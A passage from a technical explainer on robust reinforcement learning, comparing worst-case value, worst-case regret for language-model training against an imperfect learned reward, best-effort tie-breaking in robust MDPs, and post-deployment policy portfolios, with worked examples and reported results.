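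Intermediate objectives are hard to optimise, however. Benyamine and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a Bellman equation works only for the worst case, the best case or the average, and for the average only if the dynamics are redrawn at each step. If the dynamics are unknown but fixed, maximising either the average or a percentile is NP-hard. Designers who want less caution therefore often keep the worst-case objective and shrink the uncertainty set.

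### Choosing the radius

When dynamics are estimated from data, a designer can choose a set that contains the real dynamics with, say, 95% probability. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to uncertain estimates of how good each action is. It mainly uses an ellipsoid large enough to cover a chosen share of the distribution of estimates. Unlike a box, which bounds each action's estimate separately, an ellipsoid can account for estimates that tend to be wrong together. The designer still has to choose the share, and the ellipsoid's size reflects uncertainty in the existing data, not how far conditions will change later.

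Choosing a radius by validation means training policies at several radii and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If those data come from the training environment, this method favours the smallest radius. The optimal policy for an environment has the highest return there by definition, so caution can only lower the score, unless it helps against sampling error. In the earlier example, a risky action was worth 9 under the nominal model and a safe action 8.5. Validation under that model would always favour the risky action, even if a later change was likely to reduce its value to 8.

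Data from a different environment help only if the later change produces a similar environment. With a learned reward, the radius also affects the shift, because a small radius lets the policy move further from the reference policy, where the reward errors may be larger. Held-out comparisons of the reference policy's outputs can't show how large those errors will be.

### Worst-case regret for one prompt

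In their work on language model training, Wang, Liu and Blanchet keep an uncertainty set, which covers only the reward, but replace worst-case value with worst-case regret. For each plausible reward, they compare the policy with the best policy for that reward.

Consider one prompt. Let r̂ᵢ be the learned reward of response i, and let πᵢ be the probability that the policy gives it. The adversary can change the rewards by at most δ in total. To minimise the policy's average reward, it takes the whole budget from the most likely response, so

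worst-case value = Σ πᵢ · r̂ᵢ − δ · (largest πᵢ)

The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, whichever response it favours.

To maximise regret, the adversary can instead add δ to a single response. If it chooses response i, that response is worth r̂ᵢ + δ, while the policy's average rises by only δ · πᵢ. Taking the most damaging choice of i gives

worst-case regret = δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δ · πᵢ) − Σ πᵢ · r̂ᵢ

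Suppose there are two responses with learned rewards of 1 and 0, and the error budget is 2:

| Probabilities of the two responses | Average learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Maximising worst-case value gives 50/50, which ignores the first response's higher score. Minimising worst-case regret gives 75/25. With those probabilities, adding 2 to the first response makes it worth 3 while the policy averages 2.25. Adding 2 to the second makes it worth 2 while the policy averages 1.25. The regret is 0.75 either way, and changing the probabilities would increase one of the two regrets.

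Both methods always choose the first response if the budget is below 1. Just above 1, the policy with the best worst-case value switches to a 50/50 split. The regret policy changes gradually, choosing the first response 75% of the time at a budget of 2, 62.5% at 4 and 55% at 10.

### From the allocation rule to a training bonus

Minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard in general when the dynamics are uncertain, but here Wang and colleagues find an explicit solution for any number of responses, using a threshold t. Each response except the highest-scoring one gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its learned reward r̂ᵢ is above t, and zero otherwise. The highest-scoring response gets the remaining probability. Usually t is set so that the amounts by which learned rewards exceed it add up to δ. It is set higher if the gaps between the top reward and the other rewards above that level add up to more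 than δ.

With learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the two objectives lead to these policies:

| Error budget | Best worst-case value | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 53%, 43%, 3% |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks every response correctly, the regret policy has at least as high an average true reward as the worst-case policy, because it gives more probability to the higher-ranked responses. But a designer who knew that the ranking was correct would simply choose the top response, so the theorem gives a reason to prefer the regret policy to the worst-case policy, but no reason to prefer either to ordinary training.

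A language model has too many possible responses to apply the rule directly, so training follows the gradient of the regret objective. A small increase in πᵢ improves the objective at a rate of r̂ᵢ, plus a bonus of δ if response i currently has the highest r̂ᵢ − δ · πᵢ. The bonus therefore goes to a response with a high learned reward but too little probability. Suppose the policy in the two-response example is at 90/10. Then r̂ᵢ − δ · πᵢ is −0.8 for the first response and −0.2 for the second, so the second receives the bonus and counts as worth 2 instead of 0. Training makes the second response more likely until the policy reaches 75/25.

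In practice, the response that should get the bonus may not be in the sample. Wang and colleagues therefore spread the bonus across responses:

bonus for response i = δ · exp((r̂ᵢ − δ · πᵢ)/τ) / Σ over j of exp((r̂ⱼ − δ · πⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how widely it spreads. The algorithm estimates the bonus from a group of sampled responses, using probabilities rescaled within the group. It then adds the bonus to the learned reward before an ordinary GRPO update. This takes little extra computation.

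The designer still has to choose the error budget. Wang and colleagues suggest basing its initial value on the gap between the learned reward and a stronger judge, measured on the initial policy's responses before the shift. They then increase the budget in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. They choose the rate of increase by testing trained policies with the stronger judge, so a designer without such a judge could not set it this way.

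### Results on held-out scores

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters against a learned reward with about 184 million. A separate reward model acted as the held-out judge. It agreed with the learned reward on 85.7% of 5,000 pairs of responses. Each run had 300 policy updates, with 16 responses of up to 128 tokens per prompt, and each method had five random seeds. No method used a KL penalty. The scores are improvements over the initial policy, taken where the judge's score peaked:

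| Method | Peak held-out score | Learned reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus to one sampled response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Standard worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

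Standard worst-case training did worse than PPO and GRPO, which had no explicit protection against reward errors. A regret method did best, but the version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response scored below both PPO and GRPO, so the lead also depended on spreading the bonus and letting the budget grow. The worst-case method used a fixed budget, so comparing it with the best regret method is less direct.

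The held-out judge is a model, so the scores don't show which responses people would prefer. Wang and colleagues also used the judge to label the 20,000 comparisons for fine-tuning the learned reward, and to help select the regret method's settings. Achieving a peak score also depends on the designer knowing when to stop. The methods performed much more alike with a larger learned reward model that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs, as one would expect when there is little error to correct.

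### Breaking ties between robust policies

When the dynamics are uncertain, several policies may have the same worst-case return but different returns under other possible dynamics. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, so it makes little sense to judge the policy only by the worst-case wind.

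In a simpler example of theirs, a system earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in its starting state. From the starting state, the first action reaches the good state with probability x and the second with probability 2x, where x is between 0 and 0.5. The worst case is x = 0, where every policy earns nothing, so all policies are equally good by that measure. But at γ = 0.9 and x = 0.25, always taking the first action earns 2.90 and always taking the second earns 4.50.

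Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy is at least as good in every environment in the set and better in at least one. Their algorithm finds a best-effort policy that is also optimal in the worst case. It collects the policies with the highest worst-case return and keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns change between the two cases. The method applies to s-rectangular sets.

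Abate and colleagues tested the idea on grids where a robot may slip. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, chose the best-effort action in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on how the researchers had ordered the actions. With the tie-break, this rose to 100%. On a grid with 10,000 states, the tie-break added about 11% to the running time. It leaves the guarantee unchanged and only adds computation. But the method considers only exact ties, so it would reject a policy with a slightly lower worst-case return even if that policy did far better everywhere else. The researchers leave such near-ties to future work.

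### Choosing a policy after deployment

A designer can be less cautious if the final choice of policy can wait until there is some evidence from the real environment. Engelen and colleagues propose policy portfolios, which are short lists of policies from which a simple rule picks one after deployment. To build a portfolio, they start with one policy for each part of the uncertainty set, group the policies with similar patterns of regret across the parts, and keep one from each group.

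In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling and air pressure, the highest regret across 1,000 sampled environments was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The highest possible return was 2,080. The sample may not include the worst environment, and the regrets are calculated as if the rule always picks the best policy on the list.

Finding that policy takes many trials. The rule they tested tries the policies in turn and favours those that could still have the highest returns. With ten policies and 10,000 trial runs, it identified the best one only about half the time, although the policy it recommended was nearly as good. That many trials might be acceptable for a cooling system, but not for a drone that could crash. The method also requires the dynamics to stay fixed and the returns to be observable. For policies trained on a learned reward, observing the returns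 would require outside measurements of the true reward.

### What average scores miss

Defenders of worst-case methods can reply that average scores give too little weight to protection against rare, severe losses. Benyamine and colleagues mention healthcare, where errors in the dynamics can have serious consequences. Accepting a somewhat lower average there may be reasonable if it avoids a disaster.

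The same argument applies to learned rewards. Suppose a language model produces a response with a true reward of −100 once in 1,000 prompts. This lowers its average reward by only 0.1, less than the 0.16 by which the best regret method beat GRPO. A test of 512 responses would have a 60% chance of containing no such response. In the traffic simulation that Liu and colleagues used, max-min training had a slightly lower true return than ORPO but a far better worst case. A comparison of average returns would not show that advantage.

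Low regret also protects less against harm than a high worst-case value does. If every available response is harmful, a policy can have low regret and still do serious harm. In the two-response example, the 75/25 policy's average reward can fall to −0.75, while the 50/50 policy's cannot fall below −0.5.

But worst-case training protects against a severe loss only if the uncertainty set includes it. With an error budget of 2, a response with a learned reward of 1 is assumed to have a true reward of at least −1, so neither method guards against a true reward of −100. That would require a budget of 101. Maximising worst-case value would still split the probability 50/50 between the responses, and minimising worst-case regret would give the better-scoring response a probability of only 50.5%. Protecting against such a large error in any response therefore means almost ignoring the learned reward.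 To avoid that, the designer needs some idea of which responses could be disastrous.
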